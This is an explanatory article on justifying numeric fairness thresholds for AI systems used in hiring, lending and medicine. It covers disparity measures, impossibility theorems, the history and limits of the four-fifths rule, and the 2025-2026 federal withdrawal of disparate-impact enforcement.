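# Justifying numeric fairness thresholds in AI systems

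## What a fairness threshold is and what it can limit

A fairness threshold is a number that limits how far an AI system's results may differ between groups, such as men and women, before its operator has to change it, justify it or stop using it. Employers use scoring systems to sort job applications, lenders to judge borrowers, and hospitals to decide which patients to treat. Testing such a system for bias usually reveals some gap between groups, and someone then has to decide whether the gap is too large. The best-known threshold is the four-fifths rule, a US hiring guideline that treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

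Laws that require checks for bias have made it more pressing to justify fairness thresholds. New York City bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for possible biases and reduce them. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* that such laws require a check but offer little guidance on how to judge the evidence it produces.

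Fairness thresholds are rarely set at zero. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) expresses the usual practice with two quantities, ε, the gap in the direction that harms a group, and ε₀, a tolerance that the auditor fixes beforehand. A gap between zero and ε₀ is acceptable, and a larger one is a violation. The auditor has to choose ε₀ because mathematics does not determine it. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) describes it as a threshold that depends on the application and on policy, and rejects exact equality because it would reduce accuracy too much.

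### Cut-off, limit and floor

People use the word "threshold" for three different numbers, and a good deal of confusion follows.

The decision cut-off is the score at which a system's output turns into a decision. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (Charpentier, 2022) gives an example from credit in which a model estimates each borrower's probability of default and the lender classes everyone above 60% as a bad risk. At that cut-off, the lender flags 66.3% of the people who go on to default and 9.6% of those who do not.

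Where the cut-off should sit depends on what mistakes cost. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, set out the calculation for medicine. If the score is an accurate probability, the best cut-off is H / (H + B), where H is the harm of treating a patient who did not need it and B is the benefit of treating one who did. A benefit four times the harm gives 1 / (1 + 4), so doctors should treat anyone with a risk above 20%. Groups do not appear in this formula. If the score is an accurate probability in every group, and the harms and benefits are the same, one cut-off serves them all best. (In hiring, the number of interview places often fixes the cut-off instead.)

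The disparity limit is the largest gap between groups that an organisation will accept on a stated measure. This is what most people mean by a fairness threshold.

A performance floor is the minimum accuracy that a system must reach in every group, regardless of the gap between groups. It guards against meeting a disparity limit by making the system worse for the better-served group. Suppose a screening tool finds 90% of the good candidates among men and 80% among women. Degrading it until it finds only 80% of the good candidates among men would close the gap without helping any women. *Yielding Fairness* (2026) similarly points out that penalizing the gap between two groups' complaint rates rewards a rise in the lower rate, and that a cap on each group's rate can prevent this. A disparity limit is still needed, because a floor of 80% alone would permit 99% for men and 80% for women.

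Moving the cut-off can change whether a system meets its limit and its floor. Scanlan (2014), in *Race and Mortality Revisited*, gives the example of a test that 80% of an advantaged group and 63% of a disadvantaged group pass. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.79, just under four-fifths. If the pass mark is lowered until 95% of the advantaged group pass, and the scores follow a normal distribution, about 87% of the disadvantaged group will pass. The gap shrinks from 17 points to 8 and the ratio rises to 0.92, although the test and everyone's answers are the same.

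Whether a lower cut-off helps a system meet a performance floor depends on which error the floor concerns. A lower cut-off catches more of the people the system should catch, but also more of those it should not. Charpentier's lender would miss a floor that required it to catch 70% of defaulters. It could meet that floor by lowering its cut-off, but it would then wrongly flag a larger number of reliable borrowers. So a disparity limit or a floor is incomplete until the organisation states the cut-off at which it applies. Organisations could also abuse the choice of cut-off. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that an employer could pick the cut-off at which selection rates happen to match, even though the underlying ranking strongly favours one group.

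### The measures

A disparity limit applies to a measure, and four measures cover most cases. They are calculated from counts of four kinds of result. True positives (TP) are people the system selects who have the outcome it looks for, such as doing the job well. False positives (FP) are people it selects who lack that outcome. True negatives (TN) are people it rejects who lack the outcome, and false negatives (FN) are people it rejects who have it.

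| Measure | Formula, for each group separately | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | Share of the whole group that the system selects |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of suitable people whom the system selects |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of unsuitable people whom the system selects |
| Calibration | P(Y = 1 given S = s) = s, for every score s | Among people with a predicted probability of 30%, 30% turn out to have the outcome Y |

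An audit then compares the groups. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), for instance, divides one group's selection rate by the other's and subtracts one group's true positive rate from the other's.

A practical advantage of the selection rate is that it can be calculated without knowing who was suitable. An employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed, so it cannot calculate a true positive rate for its real applicants. A developer can calculate one in advance on historical data, as Raghavan and Kim note, but those data may carry old prejudice. If managers used to underrate women, a model that repeats their judgement will look accurate. Selection rates avoid this problem because they do not depend on performance data. This is also a weakness, because a system that picks people at random would pass a selection-rate threshold.

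The choice of fairness measure should depend on how the system is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that only triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. It suggests calibration for a clinical score that a physician reads against a single cut-off. Equal selection rates make sense for jobs and university places, but Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers them hard to defend for predictions of crime.

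### Why a system cannot equalise everything

Equality on every measure is generally impossible when the base rate (the share of people who have the outcome) differs between groups. Setting a threshold therefore requires choosing which measures to equalize.

Chouldechova's proof takes a few lines. Call the base rate p, and call the share of selected people who really have the outcome the positive predictive value, or PPV. In any group the correctly selected people make up p × TPR of the total and the wrongly selected make up (1 − p) × FPR. PPV is the first quantity divided by the sum of both. Rearranged, that gives:

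FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different values of p, the formula implies that their false positive rates must differ, unless the system produces no false positives.

This explained a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool for estimating whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates and equal PPV and TPR, the formula gives a false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

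Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that risk scores can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who don't.

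Using separate cut-offs for different groups can make them equal on one measure but unequal on another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example with a calibrated score and two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. With any shared cut-off, the false positive rate among unsuitable people is higher in the 50% group, and the false negative rate among suitable people is higher in the 30% group. Lowering the 30% group's cut-off to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, the same as the 50% group's. But two people with the same predicted risk can then get different decisions because they belong to different groups.

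How much this matters in practice is open to argument. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) shows that if a small margin of error between groups is allowed, many models can come close to equality on false positives, false negatives and PPV at once, even when base rates differ moderately. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which the theory overstated the trade-offs. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, under which near-equality on all their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but the theorem as stated does not quantify "nearly". These findings can all hold, and a disparity limit of a few points may let an organisation satisfy several measures together where a limit of zero would not. The organisation still has to choose the measures first, because a five-point gap in selection rate harms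 different people, in a different way, from a five-point gap in false positive rate.

### One set of applicants, several verdicts

A hypothetical employer's screening tool scores 1,000 male and 600 female applicants and selects 300 of the men and 138 of the women.

| | Men | Women | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 300 (30%) | 138 (23%) | 7 points | 23 / 30 = 0.767 |
| Rejected | 700 (70%) | 462 (77%) | 7 points | 70 / 77 = 0.909 |

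The impact ratio of 0.767 is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The tool fails if the limit is 0.8, but it passes comfortably if the employer applies the same limit to the rejection rates instead. It also passes if the employer limits the difference in selection rates to 0.1. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) uses this limit as a research convention and states that it is not a legal standard.

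Health statisticians encountered this problem long before AI auditors did. Keppel, Pamuk and Lynch (2005), in *Methodological Issues in Measuring Health Disparities*, compared breast screening among white and Hispanic women in the United States. Between 1990 and 1998, the relative gap in having had a recent mammogram fell from 16.6% to 13.0%, while the relative gap in not having had one rose from 13.7% to 19.6%. An analyst could therefore have reported either progress or decline from the same survey. The difference in percentage points is the same size under either framing, and it barely changed, from 7.5 to 7.8.

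### Other choices to settle before the number

That stability is one argument for limiting a difference and not a ratio. Another is that a ratio limit can fail a small gap and pass a large one. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails a 0.8 limit with a gap of half a percentage point, while the second passes with a gap of 17 points, which affects far more people. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, also prefers differences, because ratios grow fast when favourable outcomes are rare. But a difference limit can be too lenient in those cases. If an employer hires 2% of men and 1% of women, a woman has half a man's chance of being hired, yet a five-point limit could not detect this. Keppel and colleagues recommend reporting both measures. Jackson,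 Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Effects of Multilevel Interventions on Disparity in Health and Healthcare Decisions*, treat the choice between them as a value judgement and complain that researchers usually let their statistical software determine it.

The choice of comparison group can change the direction of a gap. In 2000, infants of Hispanic mothers in the United States died at a rate of 5.6 per 1,000 births, which was 0.7 above the rate for the group with the lowest rate and 1.3 below the rate for the whole population. Comparing every group with the one that has the best rate makes all the gaps point the same way, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) uses the group with the highest selection rate for the four-fifths rule. But that group may be so small that its rate varies widely from year to year. The largest group gives a steadier figure, which is partly why the health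 system described in *Harnessing Data to Assess Equity of Care by Race, Ethnicity and Language* chose its white majority. A fixed target is even steadier, but someone has to justify it.

Separate checks on sex and race can completely miss a gap between combined groups. If four groups are equal in size and a system selects 40% of Black men and of white women, but 20% of Black women and of white men, then the selection rate is 30% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants alike. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) instead subtracts the lowest value among the combined groups from the highest, which here gives a gap of 20 percentage points. However, each further division leaves fewer people in each group, which makes the estimates less reliable.

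A threshold can limit the gap in the final result, which is what applicants experience, or the gap at each stage of the process, which shows where disparities arise. Small gaps compound across stages, so three successive stages with an impact ratio of 0.9 each produce an overall ratio of 0.73. Pooling different jobs can also hide gaps. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined data from pymetrics, a hiring-assessment company, and found overall selection rates of 58.3% for white applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90 and well inside a 0.8 limit. The paper still analyzed each position separately, because a tool that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could look even-handed overall.

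A one-year time window gives more data than a one-month window, but the older results can hide a recent change. Raghavan and Kim warn that a model with equal selection rates in New York may not have them in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later, because the applicants differ.

### Two legal terms

US discrimination law distinguishes two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment is the claim that a decision-maker treated someone differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact is the claim that a neutral practice harms a protected group disproportionately without sufficient justification. Disparate impact claims date back to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that a disparity alone does not break the law. In an employment case, the plaintiff first shows, usually with statistics, that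 a practice screens out a protected group disproportionately. The employer may respond that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer equally well.

European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, which Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) explain in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*. Under this law, a court may accept an indirect disadvantage if the rule that causes it serves a legitimate aim by proportionate and necessary means.

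Trying to avoid one of the two US claims can expose an employer to the other. An employer worried about disparate impact might give women a lower cut-off to meet its disparity limit, and a rejected man might then allege disparate treatment. Legal scholars disagree about when such adjustments are lawful, but according to Raghavan and Kim, legal worries keep many developers from using them in hiring.

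### What a justification has to answer

A regulator or claimant who challenges a disparity limit can start by asking where the number comes from. Saying that other people use it is a poor justification for a figure like 0.1, which began as a habit among researchers.

A threshold chosen for one measure and setting may not suit another. Jafta and colleagues tested this in simulated cities where they knew which systems were fair. Their audit compares people of similar merit who live in areas with different shares of a protected group, and it should wrongly flag about 5% of fair systems. With a threshold set for a different population, it wrongly flagged up to 21.0%. Resetting the threshold for each population brought that rate to between 3.4% and 6.2%, but the audit then caught fewer of the unfair systems (22.4%, down from 27.4%). The simulations covered only one kind of audit, and a simple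 impact ratio may behave differently. Still, the results are a reason to distrust any threshold presented without an explanation of which population it was meant for.

Anyone justifying a limit also has to explain its trade-offs and who bears them. If the hypothetical employer has only 438 interview places, every additional woman it invites displaces a man. If it adds places, it pays for more interviews. In a hospital, a lower cut-off for one group prevents missed diagnoses for some of its members but exposes others to treatment they did not need.

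Finally, it matters who chose the number and when. In Jafta and colleagues' account, the regulator decides with domain experts and affected people who counts as comparable to whom, then sets which differences a fair system may show. The auditor does the computing. Jafta and colleagues argue that the regulator has to make its choices before anyone examines the outcomes, because a choice made afterwards could produce whatever verdict the chooser wanted.

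## The four-fifths rule: its text, arithmetic and limits

There is little record of why the four-fifths rule uses 80%. California's Fair Employment Practice Commission, the state agency that policed job discrimination, published the rule in October 1972 in its guidelines on employee selection. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces the rule to those guidelines and reports finding no official explanation of the figure.

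Watkins and Chen quote a story from Dan Biddle's 2006 handbook on employment testing. According to Biddle, the committee behind the guidelines made two compromises. Its members wanted a statistical test as the first step, but they knew that the commission's staff could not run one in everyday enforcement. One camp favoured 70% and another favoured 90%, so they settled on 80%. Watkins and Chen call this evidence anecdotal, and it is a single account published more than thirty years after the event. If it is right, the committee chose 80% as the midpoint between two opinions, not by measuring how much disparity does harm.

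In 1974 the federal office that supervised government contractors used the four-fifths figure as a trigger for closer scrutiny. By the end of 1976 federal agencies had two different sets of guidelines on hiring tests. The Civil Service Commission, the Departments of Labor and Justice, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, set out to agree on a single set. They adopted the Uniform Guidelines in August 1978, after a public hearing and comments from more than 200 organisations and individuals.

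The preamble to the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (1978) records that some of those comments came from employers and professionals who wanted a test of statistical significance instead, and some from civil rights groups that thought the rule let unlawful discrimination through. The agencies replied that most employers hire too few people for most jobs to rely mainly on significance tests. That is a reason to use a rule of thumb, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should be 80% rather than 75% or 85%.

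### Calculating the ratio

The rule stands in the Code of Federal Regulations at 29 CFR 1607.4(D). In the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), the agencies broke the calculation into four steps. For the hypothetical employer, they run as follows:

1. Divide the number selected in each group by the number who applied. The rate is 300 / 1,000 = 30% for men and 138 / 600 = 23% for women.
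2. Find the group with the highest rate, here men.
3. Divide every other group's rate by that one. For women this gives 23 / 30 = 0.767.
4. Check whether any result is below 0.8. The women's ratio is, which usually indicates adverse impact.

The employer falls short of the four-fifths threshold by only a few people. If it still selected 300 men, it would need to select 144 women, or 24%, which is six more than it chose. If it had only 438 places, it could meet the threshold by giving five of the men's places to women.

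The regulation covers rates below four-fifths and rates above it, but not a rate of exactly four-fifths. An example in the agencies' 1979 answers shows that a ratio of exactly 0.8 passes. It uses hypothetical hiring rates of 60% for white applicants, 51% for Black applicants, 48% for Hispanic applicants and 45% for American Indian applicants. The last three are 85%, 80% and 75% of the white rate, and the agencies found an indication of adverse impact only for American Indians.

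Employers make these comparisons by sex and by race or ethnic group, but they do not have to compare combined groups such as Black women and white men. The agencies thought that a procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex was unlikely to have one on a subgroup, but the selection rates of combined groups can differ by 20 percentage points even when the rates by race and by sex are equal. Employers may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the relevant labour force.

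The calculation starts with the whole selection process for a job, which the Uniform Guidelines call the "bottom line". An AI screening tool is often just one stage of that process. Suppose that after interviews the hypothetical employer hires 50 men and 29 women. The hiring rates are 5% and 4.8%, a ratio of 0.97, so the agencies would not normally examine the screening tool, even though the tool's own ratio is 0.767. They described this as a decision about how to use their resources. A woman whom the tool rejected could still file a charge or go to court.

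Under section 1607.3, the agencies treat a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer validates it (shows that it relates to job performance) or justifies it in another way that federal law allows. The employer may instead switch to a procedure that has no adverse impact.

### The exceptions

Most of section 4(D) consists of qualifications. In the opening sentence, federal enforcement agencies state that they will "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths only as evidence of adverse impact. They then list the circumstances in which the ratio can mislead.

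A gap that passes the four-fifths rule may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. Suppose the hypothetical employer had selected 150 women, or 25%. The ratio would be 0.83, above the 0.8 threshold. But if men and women had the same chance of selection, a gap of five points or more would occur only about 3% of the time. This is below the usual 5% cut-off, so the gap would be statistically significant. Whether it matters in practice is a separate judgement.

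The agencies gave the example of employers who reject anyone with an arrest record. They assumed that this policy would disqualify 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of other white applicants nationally. The selection rates are then 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, which is above the four-fifths threshold. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the figures come from a very large sample and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. To show that the gap was large enough to matter, the agencies compared rejection rates instead of selection rates.

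A gap that fails the four-fifths rule may be excusable if the numbers are small. In another of the agencies' examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The rates are 20% and 15%, so the ratio is 0.75, which fails. But if one job had gone to a Black applicant instead of a white one, the Black rate would have been 20% and the white rate 18.75%. The agencies considered it generally inappropriate to act where one different choice would reverse the result. The hypothetical employer cannot use this defence, because 27 places would have to move from men to women before the women's rate overtook the men's. An employer with too few applicants for a reliable answer may have to look at results from a longer period or from the same procedure elsewhere.

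Recruitment can distort the ratio in either direction. Suppose 150 of the 600 women applied because of a special outreach campaign, and the tool selected only 21 of them. It selected 117 of the other 450 women, or 26%, for a ratio of 0.87. Without the campaign, the employer would have passed while selecting 21 fewer women. Section 4(D) lets the agencies take such recruitment effects into account.

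Conversely, an employer's reputation can raise the ratio by keeping people from applying. If only the 400 most confident women had applied and the tool had selected 112 of them, the ratio would have passed at 0.93, even though the tool selected 26 fewer women. The agencies may find adverse impact despite a passing ratio if the employer's actions disproportionately discouraged applicants.

The last exception applies to employers that have not kept the required records. If such an employer also employs fewer members of a group than expected from the group's share of the labour market, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data, so an organisation cannot avoid the rule by not collecting data.

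### A way to allocate enforcement effort

In 1979 the agencies explained that the four-fifths figure was a practical way to keep their attention on serious discrepancies and was "not intended as a legal definition". Asked whether the Uniform Guidelines would tolerate discrimination of up to 20%, they answered no. The ratio gave them a basis for an initial inference and for requesting more information, but unlawful discrimination could exist whatever the ratio was.

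The agencies had good reason to want a quick filter. Watkins and Chen cite a 1978 interview with Eleanor Holmes Norton, then chair of the EEOC, about the need to prioritise among as many as 80,000 investigations a year. An official could work out an impact ratio with pencil and paper. A false alarm caused the employer some trouble but did not decide the case, because the employer could then explain the disparity.

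Courts have not turned the four-fifths rule into a legal test either. Raghavan and Kim quote the Supreme Court's 1988 remark that the rule "has not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts". They conclude that a court may find disparate impact when the ratio is above four-fifths, and may find none when it is below.

### How 0.8 became a software setting

In 2015 the computer scientist Michael Feldman and colleagues published a formula that they called disparate impact. A dataset has disparate impact, on their definition, if

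Pr(C = YES given X = 0) / Pr(C = YES given X = 1) ≤ 0.8

where C is the decision, X = 1 marks the majority group and X = 0 marks everyone else. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, the earlier version of the 2024 paper, compare this formula with the regulation and find a series of changes:

- In the regulation, agencies generally regard a low ratio as evidence. In the formula, a low ratio is disparate impact by definition.
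- The regulation concerns employment decisions. The formula covers any favourable outcome, such as a loan.
- The regulation compares several racial and ethnic groups. The formula allows only two groups, on any characteristic.
- The regulation puts the group with the highest rate in the denominator. The formula puts the majority there.

The last change can reverse a result. Suppose the hypothetical tool selected 300 of the 1,000 men and 240 of the 600 women, which gives rates of 30% and 40%. Under the regulation, the men's ratio is 30 / 40 = 0.75, which fails. The formula still divides the women's rate by the men's, because men are the majority, so the ratio is 40 / 30 = 1.33 and the tool passes. Some software avoids this by requiring the ratio to lie between 0.8 and 1.25 (1 / 0.8). The formula also counts a ratio of exactly 0.8 as a failure, although that ratio passes in the agencies' example.

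Software then spread the number further. Watkins and colleagues surveyed seven fairness tools in February 2022:

| Tool | Name for the ratio | Suggested 80%? | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn (Microsoft) | Selection rate ratio | No | 391,898 |
| AI Fairness 360, or AIF360 (IBM) | Disparate impact ratio | Yes | 178,736 |
| Aequitas | Impact parity | Yes, for several measures | 83,750 |
| Audit-AI (pymetrics) | 4/5 test | Yes | 21,159 |
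| Einstein (Salesforce) | Disparate impact | Yes | Not public |
| Mortgage Fairness Monitor (Fairplay) | Adverse impact ratio | Yes | Not public |
| H2O.ai | Adverse impact ratio | Yes | Not public |

Audit-AI's documentation wrongly described the four-fifths rule as a legal requirement that the EEOC enforces. An AIF360 tutorial applied the hiring threshold to data on medical spending. Fairplay's product applied it to mortgages, although Watkins and Chen found no mention of the rule in the federal fair lending regulations. Fairlearn did not suggest a threshold, but Watkins and colleagues came across a data scientist who looked for one there, then looked in AIF360 and used 80% anyway.

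Aequitas extended the range of 0.8 to 1.25 to error rates. The R package fairmodels likewise applies 0.8 by default to every measure it checks. Nothing in the Uniform Guidelines supports this, and the results can be odd. A screening tool that finds 99% of suitable men and 80% of suitable women has a ratio of 0.81, so it passes even though it misses 1% of suitable men and 20% of suitable women.

### The case against the metric

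Watkins and colleagues argue that developers have taken one part of the legal inquiry into disparate impact, called it "disparate impact" and produced a metric that the law does not contain. In a disparate impact case, the parties argue over which population to compare, which statistical test to use, what caused the gap, the employer's business reasons and the available alternatives. A toolkit that prints "disparate impact: 0.83, pass" addresses none of these issues. Watkins and colleagues want computer scientists to stop calling the ratio "disparate impact".

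The name matters because it suggests that a low ratio is the whole problem and that altering the data until the ratio rises would solve it. Several toolkits include a technique that does this, whereas a legal remedy would start from the cause of the gap. Watkins and Chen also worry that firms will treat a pass as a certificate and skip the more expensive work of reducing discrimination.

This argument is convincing about the law, but less so about what toolkits have done in practice. Watkins and Chen concede that they have no data on how toolkits affect communities, and that it is hard to establish how far the 2015 paper caused the metric to spread. Feldman and colleagues had described their own use of the four-fifths value as a notational convenience. The argument also does not prove that 0.8 is a bad limit. An organisation could call the measure an impact ratio, adopt 0.8 for its own reasons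 and avoid most of the criticism.

Raghavan and Kim's objections would still apply, because they concern the number itself. Raghavan and Kim call the rule over-inclusive because it flags practices that do not deserve scrutiny, and under-inclusive because it misses some that do. They compare two firms that each select 30% of men and 20% of women, one with 100 applicants of each sex and the other with 10. Both have a ratio of 0.67, but at the smaller firm, choosing one more woman and one fewer man would turn the gap against men. The rule treats the two firms alike because it measures only the size of a gap, not how likely chance was to produce it. Selective employers also fail the rule more easily, because when selection rates are low, even a tiny gap can produce a low ratio.

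Raghavan and Kim's more original point is that the rule works differently when developers build a model to satisfy it. Agencies apply it to past decisions about real applicants to find cases worth investigating, whereas developers apply it beforehand, looking for the most accurate model whose ratio does not fall below 0.8. Raghavan and Kim say that commercial developers often test a model, remove the data that contribute to a gap, rebuild it and repeat until it passes. An investigator can learn much less from a pass obtained this way.

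The hypothetical employer could reach a ratio of 0.8 without making its tool any better at recognising good female candidates. It could add six women at random to the interview list. It could also leave the tool alone and add eight women whom the tool would select to the test data. The tool would then select 146 of 608 women, or 24.01%, and the ratio would be 0.8004. Raghavan and Kim warn about curating test data in this way, which makes a model look less discriminatory without changing what happens to real applicants.

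Some AI systems do not fit the rule. If a recruiter asks a platform for the ten best matches among its stored profiles, nobody has applied, so the selection rate depends on whether the pool is everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry or everyone with the right qualifications. A firm can choose the pool that gives the best ratio. A system that writes summaries of candidates makes no yes-or-no decision, so it has no selection rate.

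### The case for a simple screen

The agencies' defence from 1978 still has some force, because a significance test can miss a large gap when there are few applicants. Take Raghavan and Kim's larger firm, with 100 applicants of each sex and selection rates of 30% and 20%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, so a standard test does not find it significant at the 5% level, but the four-fifths rule flags it. With enough data, a significance test will also pick up gaps too small to matter. Different tests can also give conflicting results. Watkins and Chen mention a 2016 case in San Francisco in which one expert's test found a significant disparity and the other's did not.

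A public number also has the advantages that the organisation did not invent it after seeing its results and that anyone with the counts can check the calculation. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) credits the rule with "intuitive appeal" and simple arithmetic, but finds many ambiguities in its definition and use. Pressure to pass a screen can also lead a firm to a less unequal model that is about as accurate. Raghavan and Kim point to research showing that models with very similar accuracy can differ widely in the gaps they produce.

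Raghavan and Kim would still keep comparisons of selection rates in audits, but add three checks: how accurate the model is overall, how accurate it is for each group, and whether the same score corresponds to the same outcome in every group. They would not give firms legal immunity for passing, since immunity would make manipulation more attractive.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are describing different uses of the rule. The defence works when the rule is a first filter and somebody investigates the cases it flags, and perhaps some that it clears, but not when software automatically issues the result as a final verdict. An organisation that uses 0.8 as a screen needs a plan for handling failures and a way to catch problems in systems that pass. If it instead uses 0.8 as its disparity limit, it has to justify the number independently, because the agencies that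 adopted it never offered it as the largest acceptable gap.

### How to cite the rule

An accurate citation of the four-fifths rule names the Uniform Guidelines, applies the rule only to selection rates in employment, and describes the result as a screening result. The examples below use the hypothetical employer's figures where they fit.

| Defensible wording | Wording to avoid | Why |
|---|---|---|
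| "Women's selection rate was 76.7% of men's, below the four-fifths screening guideline, so we investigated the cause." | "The tool exceeds the legal limit on bias." | A low ratio is evidence of adverse impact, and the employer may still justify the practice. |
| "The ratio was 0.83, which the guideline would not normally flag. We also tested the gap for statistical significance." | "The tool passed the EEOC's fairness test and complies with the law." | A passing ratio does not rule out adverse impact or discrimination. |
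| "We set our own limit of 0.8 for loan approvals, for the following reasons." | "Our lending model meets the four-fifths rule." | The rule was written for employee selection. |
| "We require the lower true positive rate to be at least 90% of the higher, for the following reasons." | "Our error rates satisfy the 80% standard." | The rule concerns selection rates and sets no standard for errors. |

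The citation also needs a date, because federal agencies were withdrawing the rule during 2026.

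## What citing the rule supports in US law at the end of 2026

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, does not contain the four-fifths rule or any other numeric test for disparate impact. Congress added disparate impact to the statute in 1991, at 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k). An impact ratio therefore matters in US employment law mostly as evidence for or against a claim under that provision. Federal agencies have stopped bringing such claims and have begun to withdraw the guideline that contains the four-fifths rule. Rejected applicants can still sue, and several states apply rules of their own.

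### Where the ratio enters a claim

A disparate impact claim has three steps. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) lists them before attacking the way the EEOC applies them. (The Office is the part of the Justice Department that gives legal advice to the rest of the executive branch.) If a woman whom the hypothetical employer's tool rejected went to court, the steps would run as follows:

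1. She has to show that a particular employment practice, here the screening tool, causes a disparate impact on women.
2. The employer then has to show that the tool is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, she can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative with less impact.

The ratio of 0.767 belongs to the first step, but it only measures the gap. She also needs evidence that the tool caused the gap and that chance is unlikely to explain it. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court refused to infer disparate impact merely from the racial make-up of different jobs at an Alaskan salmon cannery. The workers had to tie the disparity to a specific hiring practice. Congress overrode another part of that decision in 1991 but kept this requirement. The statute does let a claimant treat a whole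 decision process as one practice if she shows that its elements can't be separated, which may help someone challenging a model that combines hundreds of inputs into one score.

The ratio matters little in the second step. It can matter again in the third, where the court compares the employer's practice with an alternative. If another tool with a ratio of 0.85 would find equally good candidates, the applicant has a strong argument. But an employer can lawfully use a test with a ratio of 0.6 if the test is job-related, the business needs it and nobody can point to a suitable alternative.

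A ratio above 0.8 does not protect an employer from liability either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state had promoted 22.9% of its Black candidates and 13.5% of its white ones, so the overall result favoured Black employees. But Black candidates had failed a written exam early in the process at a higher rate, and the Supreme Court let the Black candidates who failed it sue. Likewise, the hypothetical employer's overall hiring ratio of 0.97 would not block a claim against its screening tool.

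### The federal withdrawal, step by step

President Trump started the withdrawal on 23 April 2025 with Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give less priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory.

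On 10 December 2025 the Justice Department published a rule that removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes receiving federal money. The department had a stronger legal basis for this than it would have for a similar change in employment law, because Congress has never written disparate impact into Title VI.

In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. The Office answered on 9 June that they were not, and it named the Uniform Guidelines among the faulty interpretations.

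At the end of June the EEOC voted to rescind separate guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. These had given employers a defence, because Title VII protects employers that rely in good faith on the EEOC's written interpretations. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, explains that the defence no longer covers affirmative action plans carried out after the rescission. Employers that rely on the Uniform Guidelines to validate a hiring tool could lose the defence in the same way.

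The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules for federal agencies, then removed the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations and cited the June opinion as the reason. It kept the requirements that hiring procedures be job-related, professionally developed and free of prohibited discrimination. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, the rule took effect on 31 July and has little practical impact on private employers.

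On 7 August the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced that it would no longer pursue disparate impact claims "in any context". It had brought such claims under its general consumer protection powers and under lending law. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* groups the announcement with similar moves by the federal housing and consumer finance agencies.

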